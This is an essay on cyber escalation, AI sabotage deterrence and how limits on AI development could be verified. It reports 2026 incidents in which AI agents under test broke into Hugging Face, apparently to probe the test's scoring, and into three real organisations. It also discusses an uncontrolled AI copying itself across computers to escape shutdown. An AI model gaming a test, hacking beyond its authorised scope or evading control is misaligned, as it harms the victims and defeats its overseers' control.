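The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen helped compile a widely used dataset of cyber operations between rival states. Their Cato Institute paper covers 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, each of which could include thousands of intrusions. Only about 15% were "degradation" attacks, meant to damage or destroy part of a network. The rest were espionage or short-lived disruption, such as defacing a website or flooding it with traffic.

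The victims retaliated in cyberspace within a year in 89 cases, about a third of the total. In 54 of those, the response was minor. Most of the other 35 were American counterattacks against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Valeriano and Jensen rated no response above 6 for severity, on a scale where 7 to 10 means lasting national damage and deaths. Retaliation usually did about as much harm as the original attack, or less.

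This is good evidence that a cyberattack doesn't automatically lead to a series of worse ones. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants to use cyberattacks as a threat, because only 11 of the operations (4%) won even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats.

The dataset includes only operations that became public, and it counts retaliation only in cyberspace. Other studies partly fill the second gap. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that research using observations, surveys and simulations has found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. A bigger problem is that governments choose which operations to launch. If leaders cancel the ones they expect to provoke a war, the record will show little escalation no matter how dangerous those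 operations would have been.

### Surveys and war games

Surveys avoid this problem because researchers choose the kind of attack respondents imagine. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how they would respond to attacks that had the same impact but used different means. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, reports that respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a "firebreak" between cyber conflict and physical war.

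Another survey, described in *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), asked 800 people recruited online to choose a response to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose more aggressive options. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. But survey respondents don't have military advisers or answer to voters, so their restraint is only weak evidence of what a president would do.

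War games come somewhat closer to a real decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly told some teams that they had a cyber "exploit" that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They told some that the neighbour had the same power over them.

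| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

The teams with an exploit took greater risks than the vulnerable teams, which many strategists had expected to be the most dangerous because they might strike before losing control of their weapons. Most players who had only a vulnerability said that it made them more cautious in the first scenario, and about half said so in the second. In the second scenario, 82% of those with only an exploit used it, and many teams combined cyberattacks with plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by other means.

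The nuclear results come from few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did roughly three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. The gap between six and three could easily be chance. But if exploits had no effect, the probability that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have an exploit is less than 1 in 500.

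Some teams tried to protect their vulnerable deterrent by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate if the enemy successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear attack. A software failure that looked like sabotage could then start a nuclear war.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than real ones are likely to be, and the teams had no live opponent. The results are still a warning about AI. A government with a model that finds unknown flaws may become confident that it can disable a rival's nuclear forces, and that confidence made the players dangerous.

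### Why past restraint may not last

Healey and Jervis accept that cyberattacks have so far relieved pressure more than they have increased it. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence. According to Healey and Jervis, as of 2020 no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force.

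Healey and Jervis argue that cyberweapons can calm minor disputes in times of relative peace, but that three changes could end this effect. Cyberattacks are getting worse, so one could cause a crisis by itself. If crises of any kind become more common, governments will be less willing to treat an attack as harmless. And once war looks likely, leaders have a reason to use their cyberweapons early, because these work best as a surprise. Healey and Jervis call this last change the "escalation inversion", since cyberweapons could then speed up a serious dispute.

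Michael Fischerkeller, a founder of cyber persistence theory and a leading supporter of continuous cyber operations, says in *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022) that the record supports restraint in everyday competition. But even he finds no empirical evidence that restraint would hold in a military crisis.

*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) suggests that cyber restraint may simply reflect the long absence of war between great powers. Colonial rivalry also seemed to work as a safety valve until war broke out in 1914. The paper distinguishes a balanced competition, in which nobody expects to dominate, from one in which each side hopes to end up in charge. In the second kind, losing is so damaging that both sides take bigger risks, and rules become more valuable but harder to agree on. The race for superintelligence,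 as its supporters describe it, is of the second kind.

Healey and Snyder think AI might help deterrence in one way, by making a balance like mutual assured destruction "slightly more plausible". Cyberattacks have never been destructive enough to support one.

### What changes when attacks are cheaper, faster and more numerous

Scholars often explain past restraint by noting that most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify a war. AI could change that if it lets attackers keep a power grid down for weeks, though no test has yet shown that it can.

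Slow preparation has also limited escalation. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, whose work Healey and Jervis discuss, call cyber capabilities "imperfect tools of escalation". A suitable capability may not be ready in a crisis, and using it reveals a flaw that the victim can fix. In the British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over a hardened simulated network. If such a model worked as well against real targets, it could give a leader new options for attack within a day.

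AI-enabled cyberattacks might make a crisis either safer or more dangerous, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. A president who can order a cyberattack may be less tempted to bomb, as Trump was with Iran in 2019. A state that can always find another way into an adversary's networks also has less reason to strike before its access disappears. But if defenders use AI to repair flaws within hours, access will disappear sooner and the pressure to use it will grow.

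The effect of more operations is easier to estimate. The dataset averages 16 operations a year. If none of its 272 operations led to an armed response, the true rate per operation could be as high as about 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 16 operations a year would carry a 1.6% annual risk of an armed response, and 160 would carry a risk of about 15%. This assumes that every operation is equally dangerous, but governments may get used to frequent intrusions and care less about each one. Even so, a few hundred operations are too few to establish that many thousands would be safe.

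Faster attacks would leave less time to correct a mistake. If malicious software can spread through a network before officials have met, governments will want automated defences, some of which may counterattack. Two automated systems could then exchange several rounds of attacks before officials on the two sides had spoken.

### Sabotage of a project that a state considers vital

The nearest precedent for sabotaging an AI project is probably Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Iran did not go to war over it. Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks, which many analysts saw as retaliation. But Iran was much weaker than its suspected attackers and had no nuclear weapons. If its AI project were sabotaged, either the United States or China would have far more ways to retaliate, and might believe it was about to lose its independence.

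The evidence for restraint also comes mostly from attacks that achieved little. MAIM requires sabotage severe enough to change a rival's plans, and there is very little evidence that states respond calmly to sabotage of that kind.

The firebreak that Kreps and Schneider found gives MAIM some support, because it suggests that a cyberattack on a data centre would provoke less anger than a missile that caused the same delay. But it offers no reassurance about the physical attacks higher on the escalation ladder, which *Against racing to AGI* warns could become the only option. If a government fired missiles at a data centre, even the wrong one, the rival would have to decide how to respond to an attack on its own territory, perhaps without knowing whether more missiles were coming.

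Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if each of the main governments already expects the others to regard some AI work as dangerous enough to attack. They cite a warning from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". An official who thinks the threats are a bluff, or who has never heard of them, could approve a project that a rival considers an emergency.

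AI may also make nuclear forces seem less secure. Better analysis of intelligence could reveal the positions of missile launchers and submarines, and autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly. A government that already feared a disarming strike might see the destruction of a data centre as the start of one, especially if its armed forces used that data centre. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, though they expect it to depend on how heavily the victim's military relies on AI.

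Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how sabotage could lead to nuclear war but don't estimate how likely this is. They think an unrestrained AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether racing or deterrence is worse. Their case is convincing against missile strikes on a nuclear power, but much less convincing against minor covert sabotage, which most resembles the operations that states have tolerated.

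### Attribution when nobody ordered the attack

Even if investigators identify an attacker quickly enough to support a threat, which War on the Rocks calls difficult, they may misjudge the attacker's intent. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a nuclear state might mistake espionage for an attack on its deterrent, or find that malware had accidentally spread into its nuclear systems. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that entangled and complex networks make accidental escalation more likely, while highly centralised command networks can encourage deliberate escalation. Espionage is also the first step on MAIM's ladder, so a spy who only wanted to see what a rival was training could easily be mistaken for a saboteur.

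In 2026, AI agents carried out attacks that no government or company had ordered. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked. The intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

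If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, Washington might have spent those days truthfully denying involvement in an attack that Chinese investigators had already traced to OpenAI's computers. A government that expected American sabotage would probably have assumed the denial was a lie.

Better tools for tracing the computers would not have shown whether anybody gave an order. The same is true of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A victim that found a skilled intruder and received no ransom demand could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

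The breach of the Australian health data portal was more serious because the systems belonged to a foreign government. The portal was part of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Spies want health data because it can help them identify or blackmail officials. A government on bad terms with Washington might have treated a similar breach as espionage against its whole population, or as practice for an attack on its hospitals.

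Governments sometimes blame a rival for events that the rival did not direct. Healey and Snyder recount that American intelligence agencies judged that President Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he blamed Washington for the Olympic doping scandal and the Panama Papers, financial records that journalists published after a leak. A leader who can mistake journalism for an American operation can also mistake an American company's software for one.

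International law should slow retaliation. Kurt Sanger, a lawyer quoted by Gambrill and Schroeder, explains that a victim may not use force in self-defence against a state that isn't responsible for the attack. A government that makes an accusation may also have to choose between revealing its intelligence sources and leaving the claim unproven. But Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist, points out in the same collection that the victim decides what it finds plausible, and that suspicion can be enough outside a courtroom.

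Punishing accidents could also weaken deterrence. If a government expects retaliation for attacks it neither ordered nor knew about, it has less reason to refrain from ordering them. But excusing every accident would let governments neglect safety at their companies and disguise deliberate attacks as mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to demand compensation and access to the agents' records after an accident, and to retaliate only when evidence shows that a government ordered the attack. The United States and China could share such evidence through their new incident channel, but neither has promised to do so.

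### Attackers whom threats may not reach

*What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2022) sets out conditions for deterring states and the groups that work for them. It notes that terrorist organisations that act for no state are harder to deter. Criminals who want money are easier to discourage, because good backups reduce what they can earn and police can sometimes recover a ransom. Neither measure would do much to stop a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

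A government can threaten the country that shelters the group, but this brings back the danger of war between states. After the September 11 attacks, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. The Taliban refused, and the war that followed lasted 20 years. Such a threat would make even less sense against a country whose only connection to the attack was that someone had rented a few computers there to run an AI model.

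Small groups will also become harder to tell apart from states. Investigators often treat great skill as a sign that a government was involved, but that sign becomes less reliable once a small group can use a model with similar skill. A group might even attack one nuclear power while posing as another to start a war between them, which Cold War strategists called a catalytic war. This was difficult to do with missiles, because their origin was usually clear, and would be easier with cyberattacks.

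Deterrence fails more completely against an AI system outside human control. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence requires an adversary to notice a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour, which an uncontrolled AI may not do. Sanctions and lawsuits would not affect it. If it had copied itself onto thousands of computers, destroying one copy would do it very little harm, so $C$ in the earlier formula would be close to zero. Threatening every copy might influence a system that was trying to survive, but a government that could find every copy would do better to shut them all down.

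Threats can still influence the people who are supposed to control an AI system. No prosecution could have deterred the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the prospect of a large fine might have persuaded OpenAI to isolate its test properly. Once a system has escaped everyone's control, governments have to rely on defence. Generous and colleagues recommend studying uncontrolled AI on computers with no outside connection, and preparing specialist teams before an escape. They also want more secrecy about detection methods, because developers train models on public text that describes those methods. But companies and foreign governments need to know the methods to protect themselves.

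### Research that could settle the dispute

Researchers could extend the cyber operations dataset from 2016 to the present and mark the operations that AI mostly carried out. They should count sanctions and military responses as well as hacking, and use archives or leaks, where available, to record operations that leaders considered but cancelled. If AI-enabled attacks were much more frequent and the responses stayed mild, Healey's warning would be much weaker. If the responses grew harsher during crises but stayed mild otherwise, he and Jervis would be right that restraint depends on the political situation.

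There are too few known cases of serious sabotage against AI projects to study this way, so researchers would also need surveys and war games. They could ask American and Chinese officials how they would respond to a six-month delay to their country's leading AI project, and vary whether malware or a missile caused it. If the officials wanted to retaliate equally hard in both cases, the firebreak between cyber and physical attacks would not hold for projects that states consider vital.

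A war game could also test attribution. Pairs of teams would play live against each other while the organisers secretly added AI-agent intrusions that neither team had ordered. Some pairs would have a channel for discussing incidents and access to the agents' records, and others would have neither. The organisers could count how often teams retaliated for these accidental intrusions. If the channel and records prevented most of the mistaken retaliation, the 2026 incidents would be a strong argument for sharing evidence quickly. If teams kept retaliating, governments would have to concentrate on preventing such accidents, because explaining them afterwards would not be enough.

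## Can limits be verified, and can the spread of capabilities be delayed?

A government that has to explain an accident can choose which records to release. If it has promised to limit its AI projects, its rival will also want to check things the government would rather keep secret. Slowing the spread of dangerous models requires less cooperation, but it works only until somebody copies, steals or rebuilds them.

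### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle both cut back without changing the balance between them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this seldom happens partly because the inspections that could ease fears of cheating can also expose a state's military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the rival without making the inspected state much weaker, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

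Coe and Vaynman model this as bargaining between a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. If we ignore the discount they apply to future payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded. Success is worth $G$ and the programme costs $k$. $S$ is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if its rival detects the programme or if the programme succeeds, since a new weapon soon becomes known.

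With invented values of 20 for $S$, 100 for $G$, 1 for $k$ and 10% for $\lambda$, monitoring has to expose at least 39% of unfinished programmes. If $\lambda$ is 20%, it has to expose at least 94%. A secret AI project might produce results much faster than a secret missile programme, so a limit on AI could need nearly perfect monitoring. If that meant letting inspectors into every important data centre, the inspected state might be safer with no agreement.

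The historical cases fit this account fairly well. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States reportedly infiltrated the inspection agency. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because its military stocks were so low that France might have stopped relying on British protection. The naval powers limited battleships in the same period, but spies could monitor those without inspections.

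Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much less access. American negotiators had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

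Governments may also exaggerate the danger of inspections. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders had concluded that their armed forces were resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as Soviet leaders reassessing the risk, but it also shows that a government may sincerely overestimate what inspectors would learn. American and Chinese officials could be making the same mistake about data centres.

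### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. One variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table compares some familiar technologies.

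| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos: states agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Warships: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons and modern biotechnology: states have agreed almost no verified limits |

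Limits on AI software are hard to verify, as they are for cyberweapons and biotechnology. A model that helps a programmer find bugs can help an army do the same, and inspectors who examined it closely enough to learn its purpose would also learn much about the company that made it. The chips used for training are somewhat easier to monitor. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Daley ranks them between missile silos and biology laboratories in ease of monitoring, because outsiders can find a large cluster, but the same cluster may serve scientists, customers and spies.

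Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The satellites and the silos probably both helped, since a satellite can't distinguish between two things that look identical. Governments could make AI easier to monitor by requiring companies to keep their largest training runs at separate sites, though companies would lose the flexibility to use the same chips to serve customers.

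### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

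The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that seismographs recorded 50 doubtful tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven visits would still have a 45% chance of missing every test, so a senator who distrusted Moscow could have demanded more.

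Better technology has since made the scientific problem much easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to separate explosions from earthquakes. Good detection makes an agreement possible, but governments also have to want one, and the comprehensive test ban that states finally signed in 1996 still isn't in force.

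Daley considers the same problem for AI. His reference case adds monitoring to an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

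This agreement is modest because it lets both sides continue developing AI. Daley says it depends on each side wanting warning of the other's progress. It would also need help from other countries that host chips. His main concern is that solving one part of the problem can worsen another. Sharing more data reassures the rival but exposes more secrets. Hiding some of it leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more.

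### What each kind of evidence can show

Satellites and power records can reveal a large data centre without the owner's permission, which avoids the trade-off with security. They are less useful for small sites. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. A run of $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights, would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. They would draw around 45 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. Newer chips would need less power, so satellites could easily miss the smallest run that such a threshold would cover.

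Allison and Herzog describe a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes. They subtract the world's ability to detect a programme from a state's ability to hide one, starting with scores of 50 and 20, which are illustrative, not forecasts. They expect AI and other commercial technology to improve concealment steadily, whereas detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. The same imbalance is plausible for AI, because companies have a commercial reason to train better models on fewer chips and nobody has a comparable incentive to build better inspection tools.

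A register of chip sales, locations and disposals would give inspectors an upper limit on how much computing power a country has. It wouldn't show how the chips were used, and small gaps would matter. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about two months. A register based on American sales would also omit chips that China makes for itself.

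Logs can show how a company divides its computing between research and customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company record each job it runs, including the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work. Analysts would adjust for differences between chips, decide which jobs were meant to improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals. In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts the share spent on capabilities research from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

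A company could cheat by leaving out a job or labelling research as customer service. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company allowed to spend 20% on capabilities research might really spend 26%, nearly a third over the limit. That would still be a substantial slowdown from 66%. The estimate needs testing by people trying to defeat the system, particularly because a government can help its companies cheat.

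Cryptographic proof could make the records more trustworthy. A chip would produce a statement about its use, such as that a run stayed below the limit, and an inspector could check the statement without seeing the model or its training data. This is the closest equivalent to the missile-factory sensor. The method doesn't cover chips outside the scheme, and a government with physical control of a chip might find a way to make it produce false statements.

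Even truthful statements can reveal too much. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine this with power data and hiring records to estimate when the next model will appear. The rival could also store the statements and analyse them later with better AI. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that the system should separate proof of compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, which seems sensible because the tools must be developed before an agreement can use them.

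Human sources can reveal a site that appears in no register, or explain what a legitimate-looking project is for. In 1989 the defector Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain about the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. But he came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Informants can also lie. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological laboratories that didn't exist, and his claims became part of the American case for invading Iraq. Relying on human sources also favours the more closed society. An American engineer who saw a secret training run could contact a journalist, while a Chinese engineer who did the same would face much greater danger.

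Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. If satellites, chip records, logs, cryptographic proof and human sources each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret run, the combined chance would be 83%. That is well above the 39% needed in the earlier example, but below the 94% needed when cheating brings its benefits sooner. However, the chances are not really independent, because a secret site full of smuggled chips would evade the chip records, logs and cryptographic proof together. Only satellites and human sources would remain, and the combined chance would fall to 51%. Finding undeclared chips is therefore more urgent than perfecting the records of declared ones.

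### Whether outsiders can audit a limit

Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and independently audit. Their claim is persuasive for some constraints, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a required test before release, reported an incident on time or stayed within a budget of chip-hours.

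A limit that an auditor can check may still fail to prevent harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes a stricter legal test used by the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. Any agreement the committee makes with a company to protect national security must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

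Limits on computing become less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given skill to a third each year, a threshold that just blocks the skill today will be nine times too high in two years. A limit on capability avoids this problem, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a security company, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan for slowing development. Amodei concedes that the necessary measures of capability are unfinished, so Desai thinks nobody could yet enforce thresholds based on them. Desai is right about precise thresholds, but a government could still act on a very clear result, such as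 a model taking over a hardened network in every attempt.

Enforcement depends on whether a government backs the auditor. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 falls short because it only states what the companies "believe" they "should" do. California has gone further with SB 53, which legally requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists several gaps in the law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Parliament could fill those gaps by passing an act.

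No parliament can do the same for an agreement between the United States and China. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, much as supervisors do at banks, but neither country is likely to admit the other's officials on those terms. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. This could work if both governments trusted the monitor to withstand spies, but the experience of the inspectors in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that it would. Martin and Kelly's claim is therefore strong for companies whose government is willing to regulate them, but much weaker for rival states.

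### Why cyber agreements rely on norms

States never agreed to limit cyberweapons as they had limited missiles, partly because compliance is hard to verify. An attack program can be stored on any laptop, and an inspector who searched a military network for one would learn how to break into the network.

States settled for rules about conduct. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. In December of that year the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. The same month, a cyberattack hit Ukraine's power grid, and the United States later attributed it to Russian military intelligence.

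Rules about conduct avoid the trade-off because victims can usually tell that an attack has happened without inspecting anyone. But they find out only after the damage is done, so these rules suit hacking much better than engineered pathogens.

Some states also tried to control the export of hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software" to its control list, along with the technology for developing such software. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

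That last part worried people who defend computers. A researcher reporting a flaw to a foreign software company may send working code that exploits it, which could count as exporting controlled technology. In 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. That year, legal difficulties led HP to withdraw its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. The department abandoned the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The United States didn't adopt its version until 2021.

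The evidence that the controls harmed defensive research consists mainly of complaints and a few cancelled activities, so the amount of research lost is unknown. The controls also had limited success against spyware. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and did not revoke it until 2016. The lesson for AI is to write the exemption for defenders before the control takes effect, because a rule covering every model that can exploit software flaws would include the models that hospitals and power companies need to find flaws in their own software.

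### How long a restriction can last

Restricting a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until someone else releases an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI has estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Open models might take longer to match an unusually large advance. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that a shortage of chips could slow Chinese companies, as could American efforts to stop them from training on the answers of American models, but that the delay would be a year at most.

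These averages are a rough guide to any particular danger. An open model might match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at long network attacks, or the reverse. Users also need hardware to run the largest open models. This excludes some criminals for a while, though they can rent the hardware.

Theft can end the delay sooner. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says it is "entirely possible" that China is already stealing model weights from American companies, but gives no evidence of a particular theft. The risk adds up quickly even if each company is careful. If, for example, five companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 2% chance of losing its weights in any month, the chance of at least one theft is 45% over six months and 70% over a year. The second half of a year-long restriction is therefore worth less than the first.

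A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so publishing a model spreads it more than theft does. The British committee asks for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases.

The ban on publishing dangerous weights that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be unusually easy to verify. Anyone could download a suspicious model and test it, so neither country would need to inspect the other's laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, there would be almost no trade-off between transparency and security. A government could still claim that an anonymous leak was an accident. The bigger obstacle is that Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so China would give up much more than the United States. Still, the ban is a better candidate for agreement than a secret limit on training if both governments fear small groups more than they value open release.

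### What a few months are worth

Most of the value of a short delay comes from the preparations it allows, though a delay prevents some attacks even if nobody uses the time well. If a dangerous model would create a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, withholding it for four months avoids a risk of about 3.5%, after which the yearly chance is still 10%. But if defenders used those four months to halve the yearly chance, the risk over the following decade would fall from 65% to 40%.

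Four months is enough time to patch most ordinary software, and perhaps enough for DNA synthesis companies to tighten their screening of customers and sequences. Governments have to start work that takes longer, such as replacing industrial control systems, before a dangerous model exists.

Mint warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power and the eventual release would shock everyone else. It prefers an evaluation period followed by release in stages, starting with trusted institutions. That is a good policy for hacking capabilities, where early access directly helps defenders. There is much less reason to publicly release the few capabilities that mainly help somebody make a pathogen.

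### Trials of verification and delay

Governments could test verification before signing an agreement. A company would try to hide a training run while inspectors searched for it with all five kinds of evidence. The company should be allowed to use an undeclared site, and some trials should contain no hidden run so that the organisers can count false alarms. Another team would receive everything the inspectors had collected and try to discover the company's secrets, such as the design or release date of its next model.

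If inspectors caught most of the runs and the other team learned little, the trade-off would be mild enough for an agreement like the one Daley describes. If the inspectors succeeded only by collecting data that revealed the company's methods, governments would do better to rely on incident notices and rules about conduct. An American trial couldn't show how easily China might hide a site, so the inspectors' success rate would be an upper estimate.

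The value of delay will be easier to measure once open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. Researchers could then count how many of the serious flaws found by restricted models had already been repaired. If hospitals and power stations had repaired a high share of theirs, that would be strong evidence for restricting the next such model in the same way. If most of the flaws remained, a longer restriction would achieve little unless governments also paid for faster repairs.
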